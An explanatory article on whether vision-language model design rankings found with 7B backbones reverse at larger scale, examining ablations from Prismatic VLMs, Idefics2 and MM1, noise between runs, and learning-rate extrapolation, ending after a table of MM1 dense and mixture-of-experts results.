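# Whether small-scale vision-language design conclusions reverse at larger scale

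## What design studies compare, and what would count as a reversal

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and help control robots. Most VLMs combine parts originally trained for other purposes, so a team building one must choose which parts to use, how to connect them, which to keep training, and on what data. Researchers usually make these choices by training many small variants and ranking them. The language model in these variants typically has 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The VLM a company later releases may use a language model with 30 or 70 billion parameters, or one with a different internal structure. The design that ranked first among the small models may not rank first among the large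 ones.

### From an image and a question to an answer

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one of its benchmarks with a photograph of bananas on sale and the question "What is the price of the bananas per kg?" The right answer is $11.98.

The photograph goes first to the *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what each region contains. The usual encoder is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image of 336 × 336 pixels with patches of 14 × 14 gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, with one vector for each. Most builders use an encoder that has already been trained. A common one, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

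The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own input vectors represent pieces of words and usually have a different length. The *connector*, also called the projector, converts the image vectors into ones the language model can use, called *visual tokens*. It can be as simple as a two-layer network that processes each vector separately and keeps all 576. LLaVA-1.5, the open VLM that *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) analyzes layer by layer, has a connector of this kind. Other connectors reduce the number of vectors, and *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) tested several that output only 64 or 144 per image.

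Last comes the *backbone*, the language model itself. Its input sequence holds the visual tokens followed by the tokens of the question, and it generates the answer one token at a time. Karamcheti and colleagues write the whole chain, in slightly different notation, as

LM([F(V(image)); embed(question)])

where V is the encoder, F the connector and LM the backbone. An error can enter anywhere along it. If the image has too few pixels to tell a 1 from a 7, a larger backbone will not recover the digit. If the digits are clear but the shelf carries two price labels, the backbone has to work out which label belongs to the bananas, and there a larger one may well help. So the value of a better encoder can depend on the size of the backbone behind it, which is the basic reason to suspect that rankings might move.

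Some recent VLMs are *encoder-free* (or early-fusion). They feed image patches into the backbone through little more than a single linear layer, so the backbone has to learn all the visual processing itself.

### How a design study ranks choices, and why it uses small models

Comparing published VLMs reveals little about any single design choice because, as Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, the models differ in data, training stages, compute and architecture all at once. A *design-space study* instead fixes a baseline and changes one thing at a time. Each such comparison is an *ablation*. Karamcheti and colleagues, for example, first reproduced LLaVA-1.5, then trained variants that each differed from a shared baseline in one way, such as using another encoder with the same backbone and data. Other such changes include leaving the encoder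 *unfrozen*, so that training updates its weights, where the baseline keeps it *frozen*, or replacing an *instruction-tuned* backbone, which was further trained to follow instructions, with a *base* one trained only to predict text. Karamcheti and colleagues scored the models on twelve benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation across models, and averaged them.

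Changing only the encoder measures its effect with the baseline's backbone, data and learning rate. The result may not hold if any of these change, even at the same model size, and moving to a larger backbone is one such change.

The baseline is small because larger models take much more computation to train. By a common approximation, training takes 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Karamcheti and colleagues can train a 7B VLM (one with a backbone of 7 billion parameters) in under 9 hours on eight A100 processors, so thirty variants would take about eleven days on that machine. At 70B, the same thirty would take nearly four months by the 6ND rule, if eight processors could hold the model.

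Teams therefore compare design options at small scale and build only the chosen one at large scale. McKinzie and colleagues compared recipes using 1.2B and 2.9B backbones, then scaled up only the winning recipe, to 30B among their dense models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in work on text-only models, where developers had validated their small-scale methods by showing that a large model trained on the chosen option did well, without training a large model on the rejected option.

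### What "scale" can mean

In this literature, "7B-scale" nearly always refers to the backbone's parameter count. The encoder adds only about 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters in the versions Karamcheti and colleagues mostly use. But a larger VLM is often larger in several respects, and a ranking of designs could hold as one of them increases but fail as another does.

Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of size for some backbones. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model replaces some of its feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one by one) with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Its *active* parameters, those used for a given token, are therefore far fewer than its *total* parameters. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues,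 2022) gives an example from text models. Its base-size Switch Transformer, an early MoE design, has 2.0 billion parameters, about nine times the 223 million of the ordinary Transformer of the same class, but a forward pass takes only about 11% more computation. The Switch Transformer is thus much larger in memory but barely larger in computation per token.

The amount of training data varies even more than backbone size. The LLaVA-1.5 mixture that Karamcheti and colleagues start from holds about 1.2 million examples, while McKinzie and colleagues collected 2 billion captioned images. Under the 6ND rule, a team with a fixed compute budget that doubles the backbone has to halve the tokens, so comparing backbone sizes at equal compute is a different experiment from comparing them at equal data.

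Total compute depends on which training stages are counted. Most comparisons count only the multimodal stage and leave out the encoder's own training. Brown and colleagues instead add up every stage that produces the final model, apart from the last round of instruction tuning, and call the sum *lifetime compute*. The difference can be large. SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples, which Brown and colleagues convert to about 10 trillion image tokens. Comparisons that count the same stages can still measure the gap between two designs in different ways. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares encoder-free with encoder-based models at equal loss and reports two ratios, one for training compute and one for computation per token.

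The encoder may or may not grow with the backbone. In their main comparisons, Brown and colleagues keep the vision-only part at 0.4B, nearly a quarter the size of their 1.7B backbone but only a tenth the size of their 4B one. In other runs, from 0.6B to 6.4B, they enlarge it in proportion to the backbone. If the encoder stays fixed, the advantage of a design that depends on a strong encoder could shrink as the backbone grows, simply because the encoder becomes relatively small.

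Image resolution is the remaining axis, and an expensive one. Doubling the side of the image gives four times as many patches, and the attention step in a standard Transformer, which compares every token with every other, then costs sixteen times as much. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, treat the number of visual tokens, R, as a resource separate from backbone size N. They fit

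error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

to 26 released models with backbones from 1B to 72B. Here e∞ is a floor that neither resource removes, and the other two terms shrink as the backbone or the token count grows. The fit is good, but N covers only the backbone, and the larger models within a series often come with a different encoder or connector as well. In released model families, then, "size" tends to bring other changes with it.

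### Reversal, narrowing and constant advantage

Take two designs, A and B, and train both at backbone size N with everything else equal. Define the gap as

Δ(N) = score of A − score of B.

A *reversal* means that Δ has opposite signs at two sizes and its magnitude exceeds run-to-run noise at both. *Narrowing* means that Δ moves towards zero as N grows but keeps its sign. If Δ stays about the same, the better design has a *constant advantage*. The gap can also widen, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Establishing any of these patterns takes at least four trained models, A and B at each of two sizes, and a single large model built on the winning recipe provides only one of them.

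An invented example shows how a reversal can arise without anything odd happening to either design. Measure N in billions of parameters and let the errors follow the form that Zhao and colleagues use, with the visual tokens held fixed:

error of A = 0.20 + 0.30/√N
error of B = 0.25 + 0.20/√N

The score is one minus the error, so Δ(N) = 0.05 − 0.10/√N.

| Backbone size | Error of A | Error of B | Δ(N) |
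|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.5000 | 0.4500 | −0.0500 |
| 4B | 0.3500 | 0.3500 | 0 |
| 7B | 0.3134 | 0.3256 | +0.0122 |
| 16B | 0.2750 | 0.3000 | +0.0250 |
| 64B | 0.2375 | 0.2750 | +0.0375 |

B is better by five points at 1B, the two designs tie at 4B, and A is better at every larger size. Both improve smoothly as the backbone grows. A has the lower error floor (0.20 against 0.25), but a small backbone raises its error more, and the curves cross where these two differences cancel. If the floors were equal, B would lead at every size by 0.10/√N, which shrinks from ten points at 1B to two and a half at 16B. If only the floors differed, A would lead by five points at every size.

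A researcher who stopped at 3B would have trouble telling these cases apart. In the crossing example, B's lead falls from 5 points at 1B to about 0.8 at 3B, which looks just like narrowing. But the practical consequences are quite different. Narrowing means the choice matters less than the small models suggested, so a team might take the cheaper option. If the ranking reverses, a team that trusted its small models will have built the worse design.

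Many design studies use 7B models, and A's lead in the 7B row is only 1.2 points, small enough for noise between runs to reverse it. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1B-parameter text models several times, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data, and found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 accuracy points for some training sets. If each run in the example had a standard deviation of just 1 point, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a single pair of runs would put B ahead about one time in five. With a standard deviation of 2 points per run, it would happen about one time in three. Noise can therefore hide a real crossing or produce an apparent one between two equally good designs.

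Repeated training runs do not capture all the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy on one science benchmark range over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved checkpoints of 1B training runs, so scores also depend on when training stops. Another source of noise is which questions a benchmark happens to contain. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that re-evaluating one 8B VLM with new random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of less than half a point. It warns against using that figure to judge a difference between two models, because the questions stay the same each time. If a model gets about 31% of 1,000 questions wrong, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels only some of this noise.

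Real results are harder to classify than the invented curves. Tay and colleagues compared the ordinary Transformer with the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, on the language benchmark SuperGLUE. The Evolved Transformer won at small size, 66.2 to 65.3, and lost at the largest size, 78.3 to 81.5. The ranking flips, but a reversal needs a solid difference at both sizes, and only the large-size difference is solid. The small-size win is under a point, the Evolved Transformer had 79 million parameters against 60 million, and it was already behind at that size on GLUE, a sister benchmark. Among VLMs, the *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* (2026) compares ordinary Transformer backbones with hybrids that replace much of the attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the sequence. The Transformers lead by 5.5 points at about 1B parameters and by 11 at about 3B,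 but the two are nearly level at 7B to 8B. The report describes this as a gap that closes with scale, but the gap doubles before it closes, and three pairs of backbones that also differ in their text training are weak evidence of a trend.

When a study compares many designs, it can report the share of pairs in which the same design wins at small and large scale, which Magnusson and colleagues call *decision accuracy*. They ranked 25 text training sets using 150-million-parameter models, and the ranking correctly predicted the order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs. Twenty-five sets make 300 pairs, so roughly 60 were in the wrong order, some no doubt because the two sets were so close that chance decided. Heineman and colleagues found that decision accuracy is higher on benchmarks where the options' scores spread widely relative to the noise. These results concern data choices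 for text models over less than a sevenfold change in size, so they are more useful as a reference point for VLM studies than as a prediction of their results.

Scale also matters to interpretability researchers, who study how a network computes its answers internally. They use suites of controlled variants to distinguish mechanisms that recur across encoders, connectors and backbones (candidates for *universal mechanisms*) from those peculiar to a single model. If every variant has a 7B backbone, recurrence across designs is not direct evidence of recurrence across sizes, and internal computation can change with size. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tracks the depth at which the answer supported by the image overtakes the answer that language alone suggests. In the InternVL2 family, this happens 66% of the way through the 8B model and 37% of the way through the 26B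 model. These are released models, not controlled variants, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

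## The rankings found with 7B language models

Karamcheti and colleagues published the score of every model they trained, so other researchers can check their 7B rankings in detail. Their LLaVA-1.5 baseline uses CLIP at 336 × 336 pixels as the encoder. The backbone is Vicuna v1.5, a version of the language model Llama-2 further trained on chatbot conversations. LLaVA-1.5 is trained in two stages, with the encoder frozen throughout. The first stage trains only the connector, on 558,000 captioned images, and the second trains the connector and backbone together on 665,000 instruction examples. Their first experiment showed that the connector-only stage was unnecessary, so every later comparison starts from a model trained in a single stage.

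The twelve benchmarks fall into three groups of four. VQAv2, GQA, VizWiz and TextVQA consist of open questions about a picture, and those in TextVQA require reading text in it. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and OCID-Ref are localisation tasks, in which the model gives the coordinates of a box around a described object. The other four cover spatial relations (VSR), counting (TallyQA), objects that are not in the picture (POPE) and scientific diagrams (AI2D).

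### How the study decides that a difference is real

For each design choice, Karamcheti and colleagues compare a base set of models that use the default setting with an alternate set that use the new one. They pair models across the two sets, take the differences between their standardised scores, and apply a one-sided t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary. They count a result as significant when the p-value is below 0.01, where the p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the change made no difference.

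The test has two limits that matter for any claim about scale. First, the study trains each configuration once, with a fixed random initialisation and data order, so the p-values measure how consistent an effect is across benchmarks and model pairs, not how much it would vary with another seed. Second, three of the twelve benchmarks are variants of RefCOCO whose scores rise and fall together, so the test counts an improvement in box-drawing three times.

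Standardising the scores also means that a few very low scores on a benchmark shrink every other difference measured on it, because they increase the standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation come from all the models in the study, including some that failed badly on particular tasks.

| Change | Result | p-value | Backbones trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP or SigLIP encoder instead of DINOv2 or ImageNet | better | 7.11 × 10⁻⁸ | 7B |
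| Higher image resolution | better | 0.000605 | 7B |
| DINOv2 fused with SigLIP | better | 0.00164 | 7B |
| Unfreezing the encoder | worse | 0.00381 | 7B |
| Two passes over the data instead of one | better | 0.00440 | 7B |
| One training stage instead of two | better | 0.00558 | 7B and 13B |
| Two additional datasets | not significant | 0.01459 | 7B |
| Squeezing images to a square instead of padding them | not significant | 0.0148 | 7B |
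| Mistral backbone instead of Llama-2 | not significant | 0.03097 | 7B |
| Leaving out text-only training data | not significant | 0.194 | 7B |
| Instruction-tuned backbone instead of base | not significant | 0.34854 | 7B and 13B |
| DINOv2 fused with CLIP | not significant | 0.37313 | 7B |

Some of these values differ slightly between versions of the paper, but each stays on the same side of the 0.01 threshold. For example, the resolution result also appears as 0.000566 and the CLIP fusion result as 0.4066.

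### Strong findings and borderline ones

The ranking of image encoders has by far the strongest support. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and the ImageNet encoder was trained to classify photographs. At 224 × 224 pixels, the CLIP and SigLIP models score 36.6 and 40.5 on TextVQA, against 12.6 for DINOv2 and 12.3 for the ImageNet encoder. A gap of at least 24 points could shrink considerably with a larger language model without reversing. The cause of the gap is less certain. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that CLIP and SigLIP were also trained on sketches, diagrams and other internet images that the other two encoders lacked, so the training images may matter as much as the training method.

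The benefit of higher image resolution is similarly well supported. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raises the CLIP model's TextVQA score from 36.6 to 44.5, and going from 224 to 384 raises the SigLIP model's from 40.5 to 52.7.

Fusing two encoders means joining their feature vectors patch by patch, which leaves the number of visual tokens unchanged. DINOv2 alone is the worst of the four encoders at localisation, scoring 28.7 on RefCOCO, but adding it to SigLIP raises the RefCOCO score from 61.4 to 73.9 and lowers TextVQA by less than 3 points. Adding it to CLIP raises RefCOCO from 65.3 to 71.1 but lowers TextVQA from 49.7 to 15.7. The p-value of 0.37 for the CLIP fusion combines this gain with the much larger loss, so it does not mean that the fusion had no effect.

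Unfreezing the encoder lowers performance more than its p-value suggests. On RefCOCO, the single-stage model drops from 64.1 to 42.6 and the two-stage model from 60.5 to 19.2. On VizWiz, however, the single-stage model gains 0.9 points and the two-stage model gains 6.0. Because the test divides the average effect by its spread, a large but uneven effect can have a higher p-value than a smaller, consistent one. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest the amount and variety of their training data as one possible cause of the decline, so the result may not hold with more data.

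The p-value for the advantage of single-stage training is much closer to the threshold. At 7B, single-stage training gains between 1.7 and 3.9 points on each localisation benchmark but loses 2 points on TextVQA and 1.5 on VSR. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would double the p-value to about 0.011, just above the threshold. The study also ran at least the twelve tests in the table. The Bonferroni correction, commonly used when running many tests, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.0008, and only the encoder and resolution results pass. The correction is strict, so the other findings may still be true. Single-stage training also saves 20 to 25% of the training cost, so a team could reasonably adopt it even if the two procedures were equal in quality.

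Results just above the threshold need similar care. Mistral's p-value of 0.031 would pass at the more usual 0.05, so the study doesn't rule out a modest gain from a better language model. Karamcheti and colleagues built their final models with two changes that missed their threshold, squeezing images and adding data, and in their summary they describe the added data as a significant improvement.

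### The choices trained at both 7B and 13B

Most of the table's results come from models that exist at only one size, so they can't show how scale affects the rankings. Of the 43 checkpoints listed on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the released models, only nine have a 13B backbone. They allow three comparisons at both sizes: one training stage against two, Vicuna against Llama-2, and the final PRISM models with different encoders. Because 13B is less than double 7B, even a perfectly stable ranking would be modest evidence about 70B models.

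The nine also include a 13B reproduction of LLaVA-1.5, which gives a measure of noise. Karamcheti and colleagues tested the official LLaVA-1.5 models and their own reproductions on the same benchmarks. Both follow the same recipe in different code, so ideally they would score the same. The reproduction scores 5.4 points higher on RefCOCO and 6.7 higher on OCID-Ref at 7B, but 2.0 and 1.1 points lower at 13B. It also scores higher at 7B and lower at 13B on the other two localisation benchmarks. Someone who did not know the recipes were identical could conclude that one design is better at 7B and worse at 13B.

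The single-stage result holds up fairly well from 7B to 13B. At both sizes, single-stage training does better on the same seven benchmarks, including all four for localisation, and worse on TextVQA. Its RefCOCO advantage is 3.5 points at 7B and 4.2 at 13B. Each difference alone is small enough to be noise, but chance is a less likely explanation for the same pattern at both sizes.

Vicuna and Llama-2 change places between 7B and 13B. Excluding AI2D, Llama-2 leads on seven of eleven benchmarks at 7B, and Vicuna leads on seven of eleven at 13B. Most of the gaps are around a point or less, far too small to count as a reversal. The one large swing is on VSR, where Llama-2 leads by 12.2 points at 7B and trails by 4.3 at 13B. VSR consists of true-or-false questions, and the 7B Vicuna model scores 51.47, the same as many other 7B models in the study and about what a model would get by always giving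 the more common answer. Llama-2's 7B lead on VSR therefore comes mainly from Vicuna failing at the task altogether, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two backbones.

The PRISM models combine the winning choices (one-stage training, a base Llama-2 backbone, and squeezed images) and use CLIP, SigLIP, or DINOv2 fused with SigLIP as the vision encoder. Each has a controlled version, with the same data and training budget as LLaVA-1.5, and a full version, with more data and two passes over it. The fused encoder leads on localisation at both 7B and 13B. In the controlled versions, its lead over CLIP is close to constant across the two sizes, at 7.2 and 5.7 points on RefCOCO and 6.4 and 6.3 on OCID-Ref.

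CLIP and SigLIP behave differently. The table below gives SigLIP's score minus CLIP's, so a positive number means that SigLIP is ahead.

| Benchmark | Controlled, 7B | Controlled, 13B | Full, 7B | Full, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | +1.25 | −0.31 | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| VizWiz | +2.89 | +0.20 | +0.36 | +1.16 |
| TextVQA | +5.48 | −1.61 | +6.89 | +0.88 |
| TallyQA | +3.68 | −2.81 | +0.46 | −0.42 |
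| RefCOCO | −1.68 | −11.71 | −1.06 | −3.68 |
| OCID-Ref | −0.49 | −6.88 | +3.43 | −4.67 |

In the controlled versions, SigLIP scores higher on more benchmarks at 7B, but at 13B CLIP scores higher on every benchmark except VizWiz (again leaving out AI2D). The full versions shift in the same direction on nine of eleven benchmarks, though less sharply, and SigLIP keeps a small lead on TextVQA. Most of SigLIP's advantage in reading text at 7B disappears at 13B.

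The individual scores suggest that a fault in the 13B SigLIP runs is a more likely explanation than a scale effect. The controlled SigLIP model gets worse on all eleven benchmarks when the backbone grows from 7B to 13B, while the CLIP model improves on ten of them. If larger backbones simply made less use of SigLIP's features, the fused model, which contains the same features, should get worse too, but it improves on all four localisation benchmarks. An ordinary setting could be enough to cause the drop. At 7B, cropping images to a square instead of squeezing them lowers the SigLIP model's RefCOCO score by 8 points. However, the full SigLIP model also gets worse on TextVQA and localisation at 13B, so any fault would have to affect two separate runs. Retraining the 13B SigLIP models with a few different seeds would help settle the question.

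Karamcheti and colleagues do not claim that their rankings extend to large models, and they list generalisation to larger scales, such as 70B and above, as an open question. They say their code can train models of up to 34B, so it could have supported a test somewhat above 7B.

### A second study at the same size, with different answers

A few months later, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, ran their own comparisons with 7B backbones while developing Idefics2, an 8B VLM. They trained most variants for 6,000 steps and reported the average of four benchmarks: VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and COCO captioning. Each test prompt contained four worked examples.

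In "What matters when building vision-language models?", replacing the Llama-1-7B language model with Mistral-7B raised the average score from 62.5 to 67.6. Replacing a CLIP vision encoder with SigLIP raised the average from 57.4 to 60.7. The paper concludes that, for a fixed number of parameters, the quality of the language model matters more than the quality of the vision encoder. Karamcheti and colleagues also switched to Mistral-7B but found no significant gain.

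Differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Laurençon and colleagues replaced Llama-1 with Mistral, a much stronger language model that scores 60.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 35.1% for Llama-1. Karamcheti and colleagues started from Llama-2, the later generation, so their upgrade was smaller. The benchmarks also differ. Worked examples in the prompt and questions about outside knowledge favour a strong language model, whereas a third of the Prismatic average comes from drawing boxes. Laurençon and colleagues report average scores without a significance test, so there is no way to know whether their gain of 5.1 points would have passed the Prismatic threshold, or whether Mistral's advantage over Llama-2 would have looked meaningful without that threshold.

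The claim that language models matter *more* than encoders has weaker support. It rests on comparing a language model upgrade of 25 points on MMLU with an encoder upgrade of about 5 points on ImageNet, and the size of each upgrade depends on which models were available. The new encoder also took larger images, 384 pixels instead of 224. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was on TextVQA, which Laurençon and colleagues found to be the benchmark most sensitive to resolution. Part of the 3.3-point gain from the encoder upgrade may therefore come from resolution.

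Laurençon and colleagues' most useful result for the question of scale comes from comparing two ways of feeding images to the backbone. The usual *fully autoregressive* design places visual tokens in the input sequence with the text. The *cross-attention* design inserts extra layers between the backbone's own layers to pass image information to the text representations. They first froze the encoder and backbone and trained only the new parts. They then repeated the comparison with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small additions to them.

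| Pretrained parts | Cross-attention | Fully autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 67.3 | 69.5 |

Cross-attention scores 6.4 points higher than the other design when the pretrained parts are frozen but 2.2 points lower when they can adapt, so the ranking reverses with no change in backbone size. A plausible reason is that cross-attention has about 1.3 billion more trainable parameters, which help most when nothing else can be trained. As a rough guide to noise, models with 1, 3 and 12 connector layers scored within 0.7 points of one another, a spread Laurençon and colleagues do not consider significant. The 6.4- and 2.2-point gaps are clearly larger, although neither comes from repeated runs.

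Laurençon and colleagues say that this contradicts the Prismatic finding that unfreezing the encoder hurts, and suggest that LoRA explains the difference. That fits their experiments, in which full training was unstable even at much lower learning rates. But the contradiction may be smaller than it sounds, because their appendix describes LoRA on the language model and the cross-attention layers and mentions none on the vision encoder. If that description is complete, the comparison mainly tests whether to adapt the language model, which Karamcheti and colleagues did in every model. "Frozen" would then refer to different components in the two studies.

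Claims about scale need to account for differences that appear without any increase in backbone size. Two codebases running the same recipe differed by more than 5 points on localisation, and changing the training method moved the gap between two architectures by 8.6 points. If one team finds that design A wins at 7B and another finds that design B wins at 70B, a difference of a few points could easily come from their data, benchmarks or training methods. Training both designs at both sizes within a single study would remove most of those differences.

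## What MM1's larger models and later ones tested

The MM1 models come closer to such a study than most. McKinzie and colleagues at Apple trained them on shared data, with backbones of 1.2, 2.9, 6.4 and 30 billion parameters (the middle two are published as 3B and 7B). But they compared designs only on the two smallest.

### The comparisons at 1.2B and 2.9B

The baseline combines a 1.2B backbone with a CLIP encoder at 336 × 336 pixels and a connector that outputs 144 visual tokens. McKinzie's team scored each variant on eight captioning and question-answering benchmarks after pretraining and before instruction tuning. The prompts contained no worked examples (zero-shot) or either four or eight (few-shot).

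MM1 switched to the 2.9B backbone for its encoder comparison so that the language model would have enough capacity to use the larger encoders. It reports this comparison only at 2.9B, so the results don't show how much the ranking of encoders depends on the backbone.

Four of the encoders share the same training data and differ only in size and image resolution. ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ViT-H about twice as many.

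| Encoder | Image side | Zero-shot | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 224 | 36.9 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | 224 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| ViT-L | 336 | 39.9 | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| ViT-H | 336 | 40.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

Going from 224 to 336 pixels adds between 2.6 and 3.8 points, which McKinzie and colleagues summarise as about 3%. Doubling the encoder usually adds less than 1 point, and the gain depends on resolution. With few-shot prompts, it is 1.3 or 1.4 points at 224 pixels but only 0.2 or 0.3 at 336. Gaps that small may be noise, because the team noticed early on that changing the random seed of the data pipeline had a non-negligible effect on the resulting models. They therefore fed every model the same examples in the same order, except when comparing data mixtures. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it doesn't show whether a 0.3-point lead would survive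 a different order.

The MM1 team was less successful at ranking training methods for encoders. AIM, an encoder that learns by reconstructing images, scores below a CLIP encoder of comparable size. The largest AIM encoder, with 3B parameters, beats the best CLIP encoder at the same resolution but is about five times as large. AIM was also trained on less than half as much data, and the team called the result inconclusive.

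The connector comparison covers three ways of compressing the encoder's output: averaging neighbouring vectors, attention pooling (in which a fixed number of learned queries collect information from the image), and the C-Abstractor, which uses convolutions to preserve local detail. More visual tokens and higher resolution both helped, but the type of connector made no conclusive difference at 64 or 144 tokens. All three compress the image heavily, so the finding does not cover connectors like LLaVA-1.5's, which keep all 576 vectors.

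The remaining comparisons concern pretraining data. Raising the share of captioned images lifted the zero-shot average from 25.8 to 39.3. Few-shot performance depended on interleaved documents, in which text and images alternate as on a web page. The eight-example score stayed above 61 when at least half of the image data was interleaved and fell to 45 when none was. Adding text-only data helped preserve language ability. Synthetic captions added 2.4 and 4 points in the few-shot tests. The chosen mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% interleaved documents and 10% text.

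### The "Yes" about transfer

McKinzie and colleagues ask whether the lessons learned in pretraining transfer, and they answer "Yes". They mean that designs that rank well straight after pretraining still rank well after *supervised fine-tuning*, in this case further training on about 1.45 million instruction examples. This result is not about transfer to a larger backbone.

MM1's experiments include a small step up in model size. According to the appendix, the team pretrained 3B models with different data mixtures and connectors and then fine-tuned them, whereas the main comparisons of those choices used 1.2B models. (The appendix also calls these the same checkpoints as before, which leaves some doubt about whether the backbone was larger.) Training on captions alone gave the best fine-tuned scores, in line with the earlier zero-shot result. Average pooling matched the C-Abstractor with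 few visual tokens, but the C-Abstractor scored higher with more. The team say that the connector trends are not entirely consistent with the pretraining results, though the differences remain minor. Since the benchmarks and the training stage changed along with the backbone, neither the agreement nor the mismatch is strong evidence about the effect of size.

The same appendix shows a clear reversal at a fixed model size. When the team fine-tuned 3B models, freezing the encoder gave scores 2.2 points higher at low image resolution, but unfreezing it gave scores 2.9 points higher at 1344 pixels. They suggest that the encoder needs to adapt because pretraining used smaller, undivided images. This may partly explain why unfreezing hurt the Prismatic models, which used images of at most 384 pixels. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways. The MM1 team had already updated the encoder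 throughout pretraining, so it was frozen only during fine-tuning.

### One recipe at 3B, 7B and 30B

The final models used a ViT-H encoder at 378 × 378 pixels, the C-Abstractor with 144 tokens, and the data mixture described above. The team trained dense models at 3B, 7B and 30B for 200,000 steps each, or roughly 400 billion tokens, with every component unfrozen. They did not train a second 30B model with a smaller encoder, a different connector or another mixture. They also added a term to the 30B model's training objective to keep training stable, so the recipe differed slightly between sizes.

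MM1 concludes that a recipe built on its design principles produces a competitive model at scale. The benchmark scores support calling it competitive. With eight examples in the prompt, MM1-30B beats the two 80B models in the comparison, Flamingo and IDEFICS, on all three captioning benchmarks where those models have scores. But good scores for the chosen recipe don't show how the options the team left out would rank at that scale.

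The scores across sizes also raise a question about how the small models were ranked. With eight examples, accuracy on VQAv2 is 63.6 at 3B, 63.6 at 7B and 70.9 at 30B. Zero-shot performance shows no such improvement. At the same sizes, the scores are 73.5, 76.3 and 70.3 on COCO captions, and 26.1, 22.6 and 24.1 on OKVQA. McKinzie and colleagues think zero-shot scores mostly reflect how well the pretraining data match the test format, and they chose not to optimise for them. If so, a design that wins on zero-shot scores at 1.2B may simply suit the test format, which is a poor reason to expect it to win at 30B.

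### Extrapolating the learning rate

A 30B model needs its own learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Searching for the best value at 30B would have cost too much. The team instead ran a grid of learning rates on backbones of 9 million, 85 million, 302 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using the smaller ViT-L encoder and 50,000 steps per run. They judged each run by its average eight-example score, because the loss on held-out data had not tracked benchmark performance well. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the best rates gave

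η = exp(−0.4214 ln N − 0.5535)

where η is the peak learning rate and N the number of backbone parameters, leaving out the embeddings. This is the same as η ≈ 0.575 / N^0.4214, so each doubling of the backbone lowers the rate by about a quarter. For the largest model:

- N = 3 × 10¹⁰, so ln N ≈ 24.12
- 0.4214 × 24.12 ≈ 10.17
- η = exp(−10.17 − 0.55) = exp(−10.72) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵

The formula gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.2B backbone, the largest model in the search, so the 30B rate is about a quarter of that. The team rounded the rates to 6 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the three dense sizes and kept the connector's rate at 8 × 10⁻⁵ throughout.

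The 30B model is 25 times larger than the largest model used to fit the learning-rate rule, which had 1.2B parameters. If the rule's exponent were off by 0.1 but its prediction at 1.2B were exact, the predicted learning rate at 30B would be off by a factor of 25^0.1, or about 1.4. An error of that size may do little harm to a single model, but it matters more for comparing designs, because the team fitted the rule to one set of components. A design with a different optimal learning rate could lose at 30B simply because it was trained at the wrong one. A fair comparison at that size would need a separate fit for each design, or at least a few runs around the predicted value.

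### Dense and mixture-of-experts versions of MM1

McKinzie and colleagues also built two MoE models. The 3B version has 64 experts in every second layer and 64 billion parameters in total. The 7B version has 32 experts in every fourth layer and 47 billion parameters in total, so it takes up less memory than the 3B version. In both, the router sends each token to two experts. Both use the same encoder, connector, training data, number of training tokens and training settings, including the learning rate, as the dense models.

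After fine-tuning, the models scored as follows on a selection of the benchmarks. MME perception is on a scale in the thousands.

| Benchmark | 3B dense | 3B MoE | 7B dense | 7B MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| TextVQA | 71.9 | 72.9 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 33.9 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| MathVista | 32.0 | 32.6 | 35.9 | 40.9 |
| MME perception | 1482.5 | 1469.4 | 1529.3 | 1597.4 |
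| MMBench | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 72.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| MM-Vet | 43.7 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 45.2 |

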